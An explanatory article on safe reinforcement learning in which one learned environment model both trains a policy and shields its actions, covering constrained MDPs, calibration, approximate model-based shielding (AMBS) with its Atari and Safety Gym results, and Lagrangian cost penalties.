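# Using one learned environment model both to train a policy and to check its safety

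## Learning an environment model, and what safety during training means

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot controller or a game-playing program, learns how to act by trying actions and receiving a numerical score. Some agents also learn to predict what their actions lead to. An agent can use this learned predictor, called an environment model, to practice without acting on the real system. It can also use the model to predict whether its next action is likely to cause damage. Some work on safe reinforcement learning uses a single model for both purposes.

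Suppose a robot has to cross a room to a door, and the floor on one side ends in a ledge. The *state* is the robot's position and speed, and the *action* is a motor command. The *reward* is a number that measures progress on the task, such as 1 when the robot reaches the door and 0 at every other step. The *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected sum of rewards, usually with a discount factor γ slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A separate signal, the *cost*, is 1 when the robot goes over the ledge and 0 otherwise. One could instead subtract a penalty from the reward, but then enough fast crossings might make up for a fall, and someone would have to decide how large the penalty should be relative to the reward.

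Trial and error is risky because the agent finds out which actions are bad by taking them. Commonly, the agent takes a random action with a small probability ε at each step and otherwise follows its current policy. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) also uses this method. Suppose ε is 10%, the robot spends ten steps alongside the ledge, and one action in four sends it over. The risk of a fall is then 2.5% at each step and about 22% over the whole passage, even if the policy itself is already perfect. An agent can also score well while still behaving unsafely. In a test on a slippery grid with lava, *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that an unprotected agent settled at a reasonable reward but kept breaking the safety constraint throughout training.

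It is also slow. Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026) name the need for large amounts of data and unsafe exploration as the key obstacles on real robots in *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*. The usual way to avoid both is to train in a hand-built physics simulator and then transfer the policy to the hardware. But building a simulator that is fast and accurate enough takes a lot of work, and may be impossible for tasks with much physical contact.

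### Fitting a model to recorded transitions

Each step on the real system produces a record of the state, the action, and the next state. Fitting an environment model is ordinary supervised learning on those records, with state and action as input and next state as output. When there are only a few states, counting is enough. If the robot drove forward from a certain floor tile 50 times and slid sideways 5 of those times, the chance of sliding in the model is 10%.

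The model can then produce an *imagined rollout*, in which the policy picks an action in some starting state, the model predicts the next state, and these two steps repeat. A thousand imagined crossings take computing time but cause no falls. A learned model can also greatly reduce the real data needed. Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, used one to plan actions for a simulated running robot, and needed 8 times fewer real samples than one leading method without a model and 125 times fewer than another. On hardware, Frauenknecht and colleagues describe a small, unstable unicycle robot that learned to race from 11 minutes of real driving and clearly beat a conventional predictive controller.

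Model types differ mainly in how they express doubt. The simplest is a single neural network that outputs one predicted next state, with training to minimise the squared error. Such a network has no way to represent a floor that is sometimes slippery, a gap that *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out. A probabilistic network outputs a mean μ and a variance σ² instead. For a one-dimensional state s′ its training loss is

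(μ − s′)² / σ² + log σ²

so a confident miss is expensive, and so is needless vagueness.

An *ensemble* is several such networks, each trained on its own random resample of the same records. Chua and colleagues found that five networks were enough in all their experiments. The networks agree where the robot has driven often, because they fit the same facts there, but their predictions diverge where it has never been, because little constrains them.

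A *Gaussian process* (GP) is a statistical model that compares each new input with every recorded one through a kernel, a function that scores how similar two inputs are. Write k∗ for the similarities between the new input and the records, K for the similarities among the records, y for the recorded outcomes, σ² for the noise variance and k∗∗ for the new input's similarity to itself. The prediction is then

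mean = k∗ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

variance = k∗∗ − k∗ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k∗

The variance shrinks near many records, where the subtracted term is large, and returns to its starting value k∗∗ far from all records, where k∗ is close to zero. This is useful, and GPs learn quickly from little data, but Chua and colleagues note that they scale badly to many dimensions and that common kernels assume smooth dynamics. The dynamics at a ledge are not smooth, since a difference of a few centimetres can determine whether a robot rolls on or drops.

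When the state arrives as camera images, predicting every pixel is wasteful. A *world model* instead compresses each image into a short list of numbers, called the latent state, and predicts future latent states. *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) builds on the world model DreamerV3. DreamerV3 has an encoder that turns the image into a latent state, a recurrent network that carries information forward in time, and a predictor that estimates the next latent state before the next image arrives. Other outputs reconstruct the image and predict the reward and whether the episode ends. The policy trains entirely on rollouts in this latent space. To help with safety, any environment model also needs a way to map its predicted states to cost.

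### Epistemic uncertainty and calibration

Two kinds of uncertainty get confused here. *Aleatoric uncertainty* is randomness that no amount of data will remove, such as a wet patch that makes the robot slide one time in ten. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from lack of data, and more data reduces it. A robot that has never driven along the ledge has a lot of epistemic uncertainty there. If the robot is careful, that uncertainty will persist, because it will collect little data where a wrong prediction would do the most harm.

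A single probabilistic network captures only the first sort of uncertainty, the scatter in its training data. Chua and colleagues warn that its variance takes arbitrary values for inputs unlike that data, so it could be tiny right at the edge of the data. Ensembles and GPs do better because the spread of their predictions tends to grow away from the data. That spread is still only a proxy for the model's error. Frauenknecht and colleagues treat it as a good indicator on the assumption that the network is flexible enough to fit the true dynamics.

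How far the learned model can be trusted depends on its *calibration*, which is how well its stated uncertainty matches how often and how far it is wrong. If the model is calibrated, about 95% of its 95% intervals should contain the real next state. If only 70% do, a safety check that relies on those intervals lets through far more risk than its designer intended. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) claims high-probability safety only once the Gaussian process is properly calibrated. Training the policy on the model adds another problem, called *model exploitation*, in which optimisation tends to favour behaviour that looks good only because the model is wrong about it.

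### Three requirements that all go by the name of safety

The standard formal setting is the *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP). It consists of states, actions, a reward, a cost, and transition probabilities that depend only on the current state and action, together with a limit on the cost. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, collect seven ways of writing that limit. Three kinds matter most here, with cₜ for the cost at step t:

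- expected total cost below a limit d: E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d
- probability of any violation within a horizon of H steps below a limit δ: P(an unsafe state at some step from 0 to H) ≤ δ
- no violation at all: cₜ = 0 with probability 1, at every step t

The expected-cost form suits a resource that the agent may use up gradually. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car that must reach a charger before its battery runs out. The form is an odd fit for a ledge. Suppose there is a warning line on the floor, and each step beyond it has a cost of 1. Over 1,000 crossings, one policy takes a single step past the line in each of 20 crossings, and another takes 20 steps past it in one crossing. Both have an average cost of 0.02 per crossing, but the chance that a crossing contains a violation is 2% for the first policy and 0.1% for the second.

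Limiting the expected number of unsafe steps also limits the probability of a violation, but the reverse does not hold. Every crossing with a violation contains at least one unsafe step, so the probability of a violation can't exceed the expected number of unsafe steps. Keeping the undiscounted expected count below 0.01 therefore keeps the probability below 1%. But it also rules out the policy with the single long excursion, whose probability of violation was well within that limit. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds this relationship into the cost. Over steps 0 to T, an unsafe state has a cost of 1 − δ/(T+1) and a safe one has a cost of −δ/(T+1), and the expected total must not exceed zero. Without discounting, the expected total is the expected number of unsafe steps minus δ, so the probability of a violation stays at or below δ. With γ below 1, later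 violations count for less, and the bound on the probability loosens by an amount of order δT(1−γ) unless the designer tightens the cost.

A limit on the probability of a violation also needs to state how many steps it covers. A risk of 0.1% per step adds up to a 39% chance of at least one violation over 500 independent steps. Goodall and Belardinelli use *bounded safety*, which requires that, from the current state, all of the next n steps be safe with probability at least 1 − Δ. If n is too small, the agent can enter a state from which it can no longer avoid a violation. In their illustration, a robot that looks two squares ahead avoids one vat of acid but rolls onto a conveyor belt that leads to another, because the second vat is too far ahead for it to detect. Once on the belt, it cannot turn back.

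The strictest form of safety during training allows no violations and generally requires strong prior knowledge, such as the exact dynamics. It also tends to reduce reward, as Wachi and colleagues observe, because fewer policies satisfy it.

### Safe at the end, or safe all along

Each of these requirements can apply to the finished policy or to every action taken during training, and much confusion comes from not specifying which. A robot that falls in 10% of its first 1,000 practice crossings has fallen 100 times before there is a final policy to certify.

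Many popular methods aim to make the finished policy safe, rather than to keep training safe. Lagrangian methods, for instance, subtract a weighted cost from the reward and raise the weight while the cost is over its limit. Because the weight rises in response to violations, *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) describes such methods as often effective in practice but unable to guarantee safety at any given time. Wachi and colleagues similarly note in their survey that algorithms that promise safety during training typically impose a constraint at every step, while those that work with a total cost usually aim for safety after convergence. Their comparison lists no theoretical safety guarantee at either stage for the widely used constrained policy optimization.

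An agent that learns only from a fixed set of old records avoids the safety problem during training, because it never acts on the real system while it trains. This works if enough good data already exists. Otherwise the agent must collect its own data, and something has to keep it from taking unsafe actions as it explores.

### Shields, and what they take for granted

Safety during training often relies on a *shield*, a component that checks each proposed action before it reaches the system and replaces it if it looks unsafe. The policy that takes over after a rejection is the *backup policy*. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) introduced shields to reinforcement learning in two arrangements. The shield either gives the agent a list of permitted actions before it chooses or corrects its choice afterward.

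In their example of this check, a 100-litre water tank must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres a second, between 0 and 1 litre a second flows out, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. Before any learning, an algorithm uses these facts to work out which situations still leave a way to stay safe, however the flows vary within those ranges. The resulting shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because three seconds of full inflow could add 6 litres with nothing flowing out. The shield has to act before anything has visibly gone wrong, just as a car heading for a cliff has to start braking long before the edge.

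The shield is guaranteed to prevent every violation, and to block an action only if some behaviour consistent with the given facts could make that action lead to one. Both guarantees depend on those facts being correct. The designer needs a conservative description, one that includes everything the real tank can do, but not its exact dynamics. If a faulty valve lets in 4 litres a second, more than the description allows, the guarantees no longer apply and the tank can overflow even with the shield fully working.

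Later shields accept a small risk instead of forbidding it. Brorholt and colleagues use one that permits an action if some way of continuing afterwards keeps the next h steps safe with probability at least 1 − θ. If no action qualifies, it permits those that are nearly as safe as the safest one available. Computing these probabilities normally requires the system's transition probabilities, but an agent usually learns by trial and error because nobody knows them. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues call the requirement "seldom met in practice".

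Brorholt and colleagues point out that collecting data before building the shield leaves the agent unprotected during collection. Treating estimated probabilities as exact is also a problem, because estimation errors undermine the shield's safety guarantee. Brorholt and colleagues give the example of an action whose risk, based on the data so far, is between 10% and 30%, in an application that tolerates 20%. A cautious shield blocks the action, and an optimistic one allows it. More data would show whether the risk is acceptable, but a shield that blocks too much also stops the agent from gathering that data.

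Reuse is attractive because an agent that trains on imagined rollouts is already fitting a model of the dynamics, from the same records a shield would need, and the model improves as training goes on. Using this model to check whether the next few steps are safe requires no further real experience. Goodall and Belardinelli do this with a world model, and need only expert labels of unsafe states instead of a description of the dynamics. They acknowledge that, without prior knowledge of the dynamics, they have to replace the strict guarantees of the classical shield with probabilistic bounds. Goodall uses a Gaussian process instead, with a trusted backup controller supplied in advance.

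## One training loop in which the same model trains the policy and checks its actions

An agent that uses its environment model as a shield trains in a cycle. Take the robot that has to cross a room beside a ledge. It starts with a few episodes of random actions, which supply the first records, and then repeats these steps:

1. The policy proposes an action. The shield simulates possible futures in the model and either lets the action through or gives control to the backup policy.
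2. The agent stores the observation, the action, the reward, the cost and the next observation.
3. It refits the model on a sample of the stored records.
4. It improves the policy on imagined rollouts in the refitted model.
5. It acts again, with the new policy and with a shield that now uses the new model.

The model affects the robot's real experience in two ways. The policy trains in the model, which shapes the actions the policy proposes, and the model then determines which of those actions the robot carries out.

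Goodall and Belardinelli presented one complete version of this loop, *approximate model-based shielding* (AMBS), in 2023. It works well as an example because its settings are public. Later designs built on it and changed important parts.

### What learns from real data and what learns inside the model

AMBS adds a cost predictor to DreamerV3. The predictor learns from the expert's labels on real steps to output 0 for a safe state and 10 for an unsafe one.

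The cost predictor outputs a number instead of a yes or no so that it can spread the cost of a fall over several steps when the timing is uncertain. Suppose the robot is certain to go over the ledge, but the model can't predict at which of three steps. A yes-or-no predictor might give the three steps chances of 30%, 40% and 30% and, with a cutoff at 50%, flag none of them. If a fall has a cost of 10, a numeric predictor can give the steps costs of 3, 4 and 3, which add up to the full cost.

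Two policies train in this model: a *task policy* that considers only reward and a backup policy that minimises cost regardless of reward. Both learn from imagined rollouts of 15 steps that start from recorded observations. A batch holds 16 recorded sequences of 64 steps, or 1,024 starting points, so one update of either policy uses about 15,000 imagined steps and no real ones. AMBS has to learn its backup policy because it is not given the dynamics needed to derive one. If a trusted backup policy already exists, such as braking in a car, the designer can use that instead.

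The last learned part is a pair of safety critics. Each is a network that estimates how much cost the task policy will run up from a state s:

V(s) = E[c₁ + γc₂ + γ²c₃ + …]

Here c₁ is the cost at the next step, γ is 0.997, and the sum ends at the first violation. Ending it there keeps V at or below 10, the cost of one violation. Otherwise two falls at steps 40 and 45 would add up to about 17.7 and count as worse than a single fall at the next step.

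The critics can learn about costs more than 15 steps away even though the rollouts are short. The training target for a state combines the imagined costs over the next few steps with the critics' own estimate for the state where the rollout stops. Over many updates, the estimates for earlier states come to reflect distant costs. *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023), a forerunner of AMBS, illustrates this with the conveyor-belt example. The robot can avoid the belt without looking further ahead if its critics have learned that the belt squares are costly, but the world model must first have learned where the belt leads.

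Critics trained partly on their own estimates tend to overestimate, and an inflated cost makes the shield block too many actions. AMBS therefore trains two critics and uses the lower of their values, but the remaining error is then more likely to make the check too lenient.

| Part of AMBS | Where it learns | What it does on the real system |
|---|---|---|
| World model with cost predictor | Stored real records | Simulates futures in every check |
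| Task policy | Imagined rollouts | Proposes actions, and picks the later actions in each simulated future |
| Backup policy | Imagined rollouts | Acts when a check fails |
| Two safety critics | Imagined rollouts of the task policy | Estimate the cost beyond the end of each simulated future |
| Shield | Nothing to learn | Runs the check before each action |

The task policy trains without the shield, so it can fall off the ledge any number of times in imagined rollouts without causing harm. But its training objective discourages a fall only if the fall also reduces reward, so the policy may keep proposing an unsafe action that the shield keeps rejecting.

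### One check with the published settings

Suppose the robot is driving beside the ledge and the task policy proposes to speed up. The shield simulates 512 futures from the current latent state, each starting with the proposed action. After that, the task policy picks every action and the world model predicts what follows, up to step 15. The futures differ because the policy and the model's predictions are both partly random.

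Each future then gets a score:

c₁ + γc₂ + … + γ¹³c₁₄ + V(s₁₅)

The score of a predicted future is the predicted cost of its first 14 steps plus the lower of the two critics' estimates for the state at step 15. The future counts as safe if its score is below γ²⁹ × 10, or about 9.17. This threshold is the discounted cost of a single violation at step 30, AMBS's intended look-ahead. A violation costs less the later it happens, so one before step 30 would exceed the threshold.

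Goodall and Belardinelli use the critics for the second half of the 30 steps, although simulating all of them would be simpler. They consider long rollouts impractical because each prediction starts from the previous one, so errors build up.

Finally, AMBS counts the safe futures. The allowed violation probability is 0.1, so 90% of the futures would have to be safe if the estimate were exact. AMBS adds an error margin of 0.09 and requires 99%. Since 99% of 512 is 506.88, the action needs at least 507 safe futures to pass. If six or more futures include a fall, the backup policy takes over and brakes.

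If the estimate is off by no more than 0.09, an action that passes is safe with a probability of at least 90%. An error bound, which assumes the world model is already close to the real dynamics, guided the choice of the margin and the number of futures. The margin also causes false alarms. An action that is safe 95% of the time meets the 90% requirement, but about 26 of its 512 futures will be unsafe, so it fails. The forerunner also considers subtracting the margin, which would require only 81% of futures to be safe. That would let nearly every acceptable action through, along with some unacceptable ones.

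The check is coarser beyond step 15, because the critics return an average. Suppose the robot reaches a state from which the task policy goes over the ledge half the time. The critics' value there is about 5, which is below 9.17, so a future ending there counts as safe. If all 512 futures ended in such states, the action would pass despite a 50% risk of a fall. The averaging would not matter if every state led to one fixed outcome, because the value would then be close to either 0 or 10 for violations in the near future. But the Atari games in the AMBS experiment have random outcomes, since each action has a 25% chance of being a repeat of the previous one.

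The task policy stays in control throughout every simulated future, although on the real system the shield would check it again at the next step. So a fall at step 14 counts against the action even if the shield could easily have stepped in at step 10. This gives an early warning, but it also stops the robot in situations it could still have escaped. When an action fails the check, AMBS executes the backup policy's action without checking it. If the robot is already moving too fast to brake in time, the backup policy can't save it, and the check can't distinguish this case from one where braking would work.

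Checking one real action takes 512 × 15 = 7,680 imagined steps. This is feasible because latent states are much smaller than images. An earlier shield for Atari agents looked ahead in the game's own simulator, which took substantial computation even for five steps. Goodall and Belardinelli found this shield too unwieldy to use during training.

### Shielding while the model is still poor

Early in training, the cost predictor may label safe states unsafe and unsafe states safe. If it starts by labelling every state unsafe, the shield rejects every action the policy proposes. The agent then explores little, the model gets little useful data, and the labels may stay wrong.

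*Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (He, León and Belardinelli, 2021) described this problem and introduced *latent shielding*, the design that AMBS extends. It also used one world model to train a policy and run a shield. The model was an earlier version of Dreamer with an added output that labels latent states as safe or unsafe. But the shield checked only 2 steps ahead in one test environment and 6 in the other, with 20 or 10 sampled futures per check. It had no safety critics to extend that horizon and no learned backup policy. When an action failed the check, the shield tried other actions until it found one with a safe predicted future, or took a random action if there was none.

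He and colleagues addressed the problem in the early phase by introducing the shield gradually. In a grid world where the agent must reach targets without entering red squares, the shield was off for the first 10 episodes. It was then on in every third episode until episode 20, in every second one until episode 30, and in every episode after that. The shield also became stricter as the model improved, with the violation probability that triggered it falling from 0.5 to 0.125 during training. Over the first 100 episodes, agents trained on this schedule consistently collected more reward than agents shielded from the start. The drawback is that the agent has no protection when it has learned least. They accept this because, without prior training, the agent has to visit unsafe states to learn what they are.

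He and colleagues also gave the agent a negative reward whenever it broke the safety rule or the shield intervened, so the policy gradually learned to avoid actions that the shield would reject.

Averaged over five training runs, the latent shield reduced violations during training from 2,306 to 1,262 in a fixed grid and from 158 to 92 in the harder version of a task where a car must stop near a cliff edge. In randomly generated grids, violations fell only from 15,309 to 14,018, well within the variation between runs. A shield with access to the real simulator allowed no violations in either grid world, so the fixed-grid result roughly indicates how much safety is lost by using a learned model instead.

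The agent with access to the simulator also trained a world model, but that model's predictions looked worse than those of the agent with the latent shield. He and colleagues suggest that this may be because the agent with simulator access never entered an unsafe state and so had trouble representing one.

AMBS drops both the schedule and the negative reward, and keeps the shield on throughout training after the initial random episodes. Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge that this leaves few guarantees early in training, because every component, including the backup policy, starts from scratch. They suggest starting from existing records or expert data, but did not test this. Researchers are still studying whether a period without the shield helps. Brorholt and colleagues examine this, along with how often to update the shield, in their 2026 experiments on shields built from learned transition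 probabilities.

### Results on five Atari games

Goodall and Belardinelli tested AMBS on five Atari games with safety labels from earlier work. In Enduro, a racing game, the agent must not crash its car. In KungFuMaster it must not lose energy or a life, and in Assault it must not be hit or overheat its weapon. In Seaquest the agent's submarine must avoid hits, must not run out of oxygen, and may surface only with a rescued diver on board. In DoubleDunk, a basketball game, the agent must follow rules of play by not stepping out of bounds or shooting before clearing the ball.

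Each agent trained for 10 million interactions (about 185 hours of play), a fifth of the usual number. The comparison includes DreamerV3 without a shield and a Lagrangian version of DreamerV3. It also includes IQN and Rainbow, two agents that learn without an environment model and get no information about cost. The table lists all violations during training and the best score in any single episode.

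| Game | Measure | DreamerV3 | AMBS | Lagrangian | IQN | Rainbow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | Violations | 18,745 | 12,638 | 16,802 | 24,462 | 24,019 |
| | Best score | 14,738 | 44,467 | 19,832 | 9,959 | 9,632 |
| DoubleDunk | Violations | 877,499 | 66,248 | 359,018 | 188,363 | did not converge |
| | Best score | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 | did not converge |
| Enduro | Violations | 167,933 | 132,147 | 174,217 | 129,012 | 108,000 |
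| | Best score | 2,369 | 2,367 | 2,365 | 2,375 | 2,383 |
| KungFuMaster | Violations | 427,476 | 10,936 | 567,559 | 284,909 | 612,762 |
| | Best score | 97,000 | 117,200 | 97,200 | 51,600 | 59,500 |
| Seaquest | Violations | 73,641 | 40,147 | 64,679 | 53,516 | 67,101 |
| | Best score | 4,860 | 145,550 | 1,940 | 34,150 | 1,900 |

AMBS had fewer violations than unshielded DreamerV3 in all five games. The largest drop was in KungFuMaster, from 427,476 to 10,936, or 97%. Violations fell by 92% in DoubleDunk, 45% in Seaquest and 33% in Assault.

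The results were weakest on Enduro, where violations fell by only 21%, from 167,933 to 132,147. Rainbow and IQN, which had no model, shield or cost signal, committed fewer violations than AMBS (108,000 and 129,012) and had slightly higher best scores. Goodall and Belardinelli have no clear explanation but suggest that DreamerV3 may suit this game less well. If so, the shield made up for only part of the disadvantage that came with the world model.

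All of these numbers come from one training run per agent and game. The 21% drop in Enduro could therefore be luck, though the 39-fold drop in KungFuMaster is hard to explain that way. The best scores are even less reliable, because each is the maximum of a single run. In Seaquest, for example, the shielded agent's best score was about 30 times that of unshielded DreamerV3. But in the forerunner, which used the older DreamerV2 and a stricter rule for surfacing, the shield lowered the best Seaquest score from 11,400 to 7,040, also in a single run.

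The Lagrangian version did worse than plain DreamerV3 in Enduro and KungFuMaster, and the authors suspect it needs more tuning. They ran it with default settings from a different benchmark, so the comparison doesn't show how well a tuned Lagrangian agent would do. Because the experiment compares only whole agents, it also can't show how much of the improvement came from the critics, the backup policy or the look-ahead.

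Even with the shield, thousands of violations remain. KungFuMaster still has about one per minute of play, and Enduro has one every five seconds. Some violations are expected, because the shield's settings allow them in up to a tenth of 30-step stretches. Ten million steps contain about 333,000 such stretches, so one violation in each allowed stretch would total about 33,000. DoubleDunk, Enduro and Seaquest all exceed that. The comparison is rough, since one stretch can contain several violations, but it suggests that the shield often failed to achieve the level of safety it was set to require. A violation in a game loses points or lives, but a real robot that went over a ledge once a minute would not get through its training.

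The good scores also depend on the choice of games. Losing a life or crashing a car usually loses points, so training a policy only to maximise reward already discourages most violations. Goodall and Belardinelli point out that reward and safety may not always align this well.

### What later versions changed

When reward and safety don't align, the task policy can get stuck proposing unsafe actions with high reward. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) report that this happened in robot tasks. Their design, *RECREG*, the newest in this line, gives rejected actions a value of zero when it updates the task policy, at least in the version for problems small enough to list every state and action. For continuous control, *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (2024) addresses the same problem in the task policy's training.

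*RECREG* keeps DreamerV3 and the cost predictor but changes the check. Each simulated future still begins with the proposed action, and the backup policy picks every action after that. If the robot proposes speeding up beside the ledge, the check now estimates whether it could still brake in time afterwards. This permits some fast driving that AMBS would reject. An action passes only if the model predicts that the backup policy can still avoid danger afterwards, which AMBS never checks. The Gaussian process design by Goodall uses the same kind of check with its trusted backup controller.

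Goodall and Belardinelli compared the new design with AMBS on Seaquest, this time over five runs and with two safety rules. *RECREG* collected more reward than AMBS and a Lagrangian agent under both rules, with a low rate of violations. Under the first rule, which was close to the one in the 2023 experiment, even DreamerV3 without any safety mechanism had a low violation rate, because following the rule is nearly the same as playing well. The second rule gave the agent 30 steps to surface after picking up a diver.

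## Putting predicted safety costs into the policy's training objective

Suppose the shortest way to the door runs along the ledge, and the robot's task policy was trained on reward alone. The task policy proposes driving forward along the edge, the shield rejects the action, and the backup policy brakes. One step later the robot is in almost the same place, so the task policy proposes the same action and the shield rejects it again. The robot makes little progress and never takes the longer, safe route, because the task policy favours the short one and the backup policy is not designed to reach the door.

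Goodall and Belardinelli describe this conflict in *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments*, where they moved AMBS from Atari games to Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot navigation tasks. Reward and safety conflict more there than in the Atari games because the quickest route often crosses a hazard. The unmodified AMBS agent's scores varied widely, and Goodall and Belardinelli suspect that the conflict between policy and shield was the cause.

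### Three penalties for AMBS

Their remedy was to give the task policy some information about safety while it trains. Normally, the policy update makes an action more likely in proportion to G, the discounted reward that follows it in an imagined rollout. The simplest penalty replaces G with

G − α G_C

where G_C is the discounted cost in the same rollout and α is a fixed weight, set to 1. The world model already predicts cost for the shield, so this needs no new data.

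Because a large reward can still outweigh this penalty, the other two also shrink G when behaviour is unsafe. PLPG shrinks it according to how much an action raises the backup policy's expected future cost. An increase of 1 leaves only e⁻¹, or 37%, of the reward signal. COPT multiplies G by a weight that falls as the rollout's cost rises. Based on the published formula and settings, a rollout keeps about 72% of its reward signal with no violations, 49% with one unsafe step, and 2% with five.

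The tests used three tasks in which the agent sees a small camera image and scores a point for each goal it reaches. In PointGoal1 and CarGoal1, the agent must stay out of marked hazard zones. PointGoal2 is larger, has more obstacles, and adds vases that the agent must not hit. The comparison agent was DreamerV3 with a Lagrangian penalty and no shield. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Task and training steps | Measure | AMBS, simple penalty | AMBS, PLPG | AMBS, COPT | DreamerV3, Lagrangian |
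|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1, 1 million | Score | 17.32 | 17.76 | 18.19 | 19.15 |
| | Violations | 9,354 | 13,937 | 10,766 | 24,996 |
| PointGoal2, 1.5 million | Score | 10.64 | 10.30 | 9.16 | 15.78 |
| | Violations | 29,720 | 30,673 | 30,839 | 52,157 |
| CarGoal1, 1 million | Score | 8.87 | 5.86 | 5.96 | 11.23 |
| | Violations | 11,423 | 13,236 | 14,500 | 28,639 |
| PointGoal1, 10 million | Score | 16.60 | 19.45 | 18.66 | 19.74 |
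| | Violations | 19,039 | 17,049 | 18,320 | 46,153 |

With the simple penalty, AMBS had 63% fewer violations than the Lagrangian agent on PointGoal1, 43% fewer on PointGoal2 and 60% fewer on CarGoal1. Its scores were also lower, by 10%, 33% and 21%. In the short runs, the two more elaborate penalties brought no clear benefit. But over 10 million steps, the agent with the simple penalty became unstable and ended with the lowest score. Goodall and Belardinelli found that agents with the other two penalties stayed steadier.

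The comparison doesn't separate the shield's effect from the penalty's, because the Lagrangian agent differed in both. Its weight on cost also started at only 0.01, a default from another project. For all four agents, total violations on PointGoal1 after 10 million steps are at most about twice the total after 1 million, so roughly half or more seem to happen in the first tenth of training.

### The Lagrangian objective in imagination

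The Lagrangian method replaces the fixed α with a multiplier λ that changes as training goes on. The policy maximises

J_R − λ (J_C − d)

where J_R is the expected total reward, J_C is the expected total cost and d is the cost limit. After each policy update, the multiplier changes by a step size η times the excess cost, and never drops below zero:

λ ← max(0, λ + η (J_C − d))

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes putting safety costs into the training objective as often the most practical way to train constrained policies. An agent with a world model can estimate both total reward and total safety cost from imagined rollouts.

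For the robot with a warning line on the floor, each step past the line has a cost of 1, the limit is 1 per crossing, and η is 0.1. A fast crossing has a reward of 10 but takes 4 steps past the line, while a slow one has a reward of 8 and averages 0.5 steps past it. With λ at 0.5, the fast crossing scores 10 − 0.5 × 3 = 8.5 and the slow one 8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 8.25, so training favours the fast crossing. That crossing exceeds the limit by 3, which raises λ to 0.8. The fast crossing then scores 7.6 and the slow one 8.4, so training shifts the policy towards the slow crossing.

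The slow crossing is below the limit, so λ falls by 0.05 per update. After five updates λ is 0.55, and the fast crossing scores higher again. A real policy changes gradually rather than jumping between two routes, but its cost can swing around the limit in the same way. The Lagrangian agent in the Safety Gym comparison uses an *augmented* version of the method, which reduces the swings by keeping each new λ close to the previous one.

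Now suppose the model underestimates cost and predicts only a fifth of the true value, 0.8 for the fast crossing and 0.1 for the slow one. Both appear to be within the limit, so the policy settles on the fast crossing and λ falls by 0.02 per update. Starting from 0.8, λ reaches zero after 40 updates, and from then on the policy trains on reward alone. The training statistics show the constraint as met, but the real robot takes four times the permitted number of steps past the line.

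One safeguard is to update λ with the cost measured on the real system. Each fast crossing then raises λ by 0.3. The slow crossing becomes the better choice once λ exceeds about 2.86, which takes seven updates. The robot keeps breaking the limit until then, and the correction works only because the model still predicts a higher cost for the fast crossing. If it predicted the same cost for both, no value of λ could make the slow crossing score higher. Other designs deliberately overestimate costs or end an imagined rollout at its first violation.

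A policy can also miss its cost limit because the multiplier on predicted cost is poorly set. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) compared a learned multiplier with a fixed one that gives predicted cost the same weight as reward. The fixed multiplier cut cost by more than half compared with an agent that ignored safety, and it met a tight limit that the learned multiplier missed. The miss therefore probably came from the learned multiplier rather than from the model's cost estimates. The tests covered just one task per benchmark.

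Some agents calculate how a small change in an action would change the model's predicted states, rewards and costs, and adjust the policy accordingly. *Risk-Aware Decision-Making for Autonomous Overtaking* (2026) trains a driving policy this way with a Lagrangian objective, and claims that the policy strictly adheres to its safety constraints. But the optimisation uses imagined trajectories, so the claim holds on a real road only to the extent that the model's predictions are accurate there.

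These calculations also become less reliable over long rollouts. *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov, 2026) uses a high-level policy that picks nearby subgoals and a low-level policy that drives to them. When the low-level policy was trained on the total predicted cost of a rollout, prediction errors accumulated and the updates became unstable, especially over 10 to 20 steps. Safety improved when training used the predicted cost of just one randomly chosen step from each rollout. Over many updates, the sampled steps still cover the whole rollout.

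### Planning with predicted cost

The model can also help choose actions while the robot is running. Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDreamer*, added safety costs to DreamerV3 and used the resulting world model to plan. Before each action, the planner goes through these steps:

1. It samples many short action sequences at random, plus some from a policy that trained on reward.
2. The world model predicts the reward and cost of each sequence.
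3. The planner keeps the sequences whose predicted cost is within the limit and ranks them by reward. If too few are within the limit, it ranks all of them by cost instead, lowest first.
4. It samples new sequences close to the best ones and repeats the process.

After the last round, the robot carries out only the first action, and then plans again.

The planner compares a short plan with a limit for a whole episode by treating the plan's average cost per step as constant over the episode. If the limit is 2 for a 1,000-step episode, the predicted cost of a 15-step plan must be below 0.03. Huang and colleagues use this rough estimate to avoid errors in the critic that predicts long-term cost.

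A second version of SafeDreamer ranks the safe sequences by reward minus λ times cost, and updates λ from the real cost of each episode, so it has the safeguard described above. Planning before every action takes time, so a third version trains an ordinary policy on 15-step imagined rollouts with an augmented Lagrangian objective. Huang and colleagues report nearly zero cost on various tasks in Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym.

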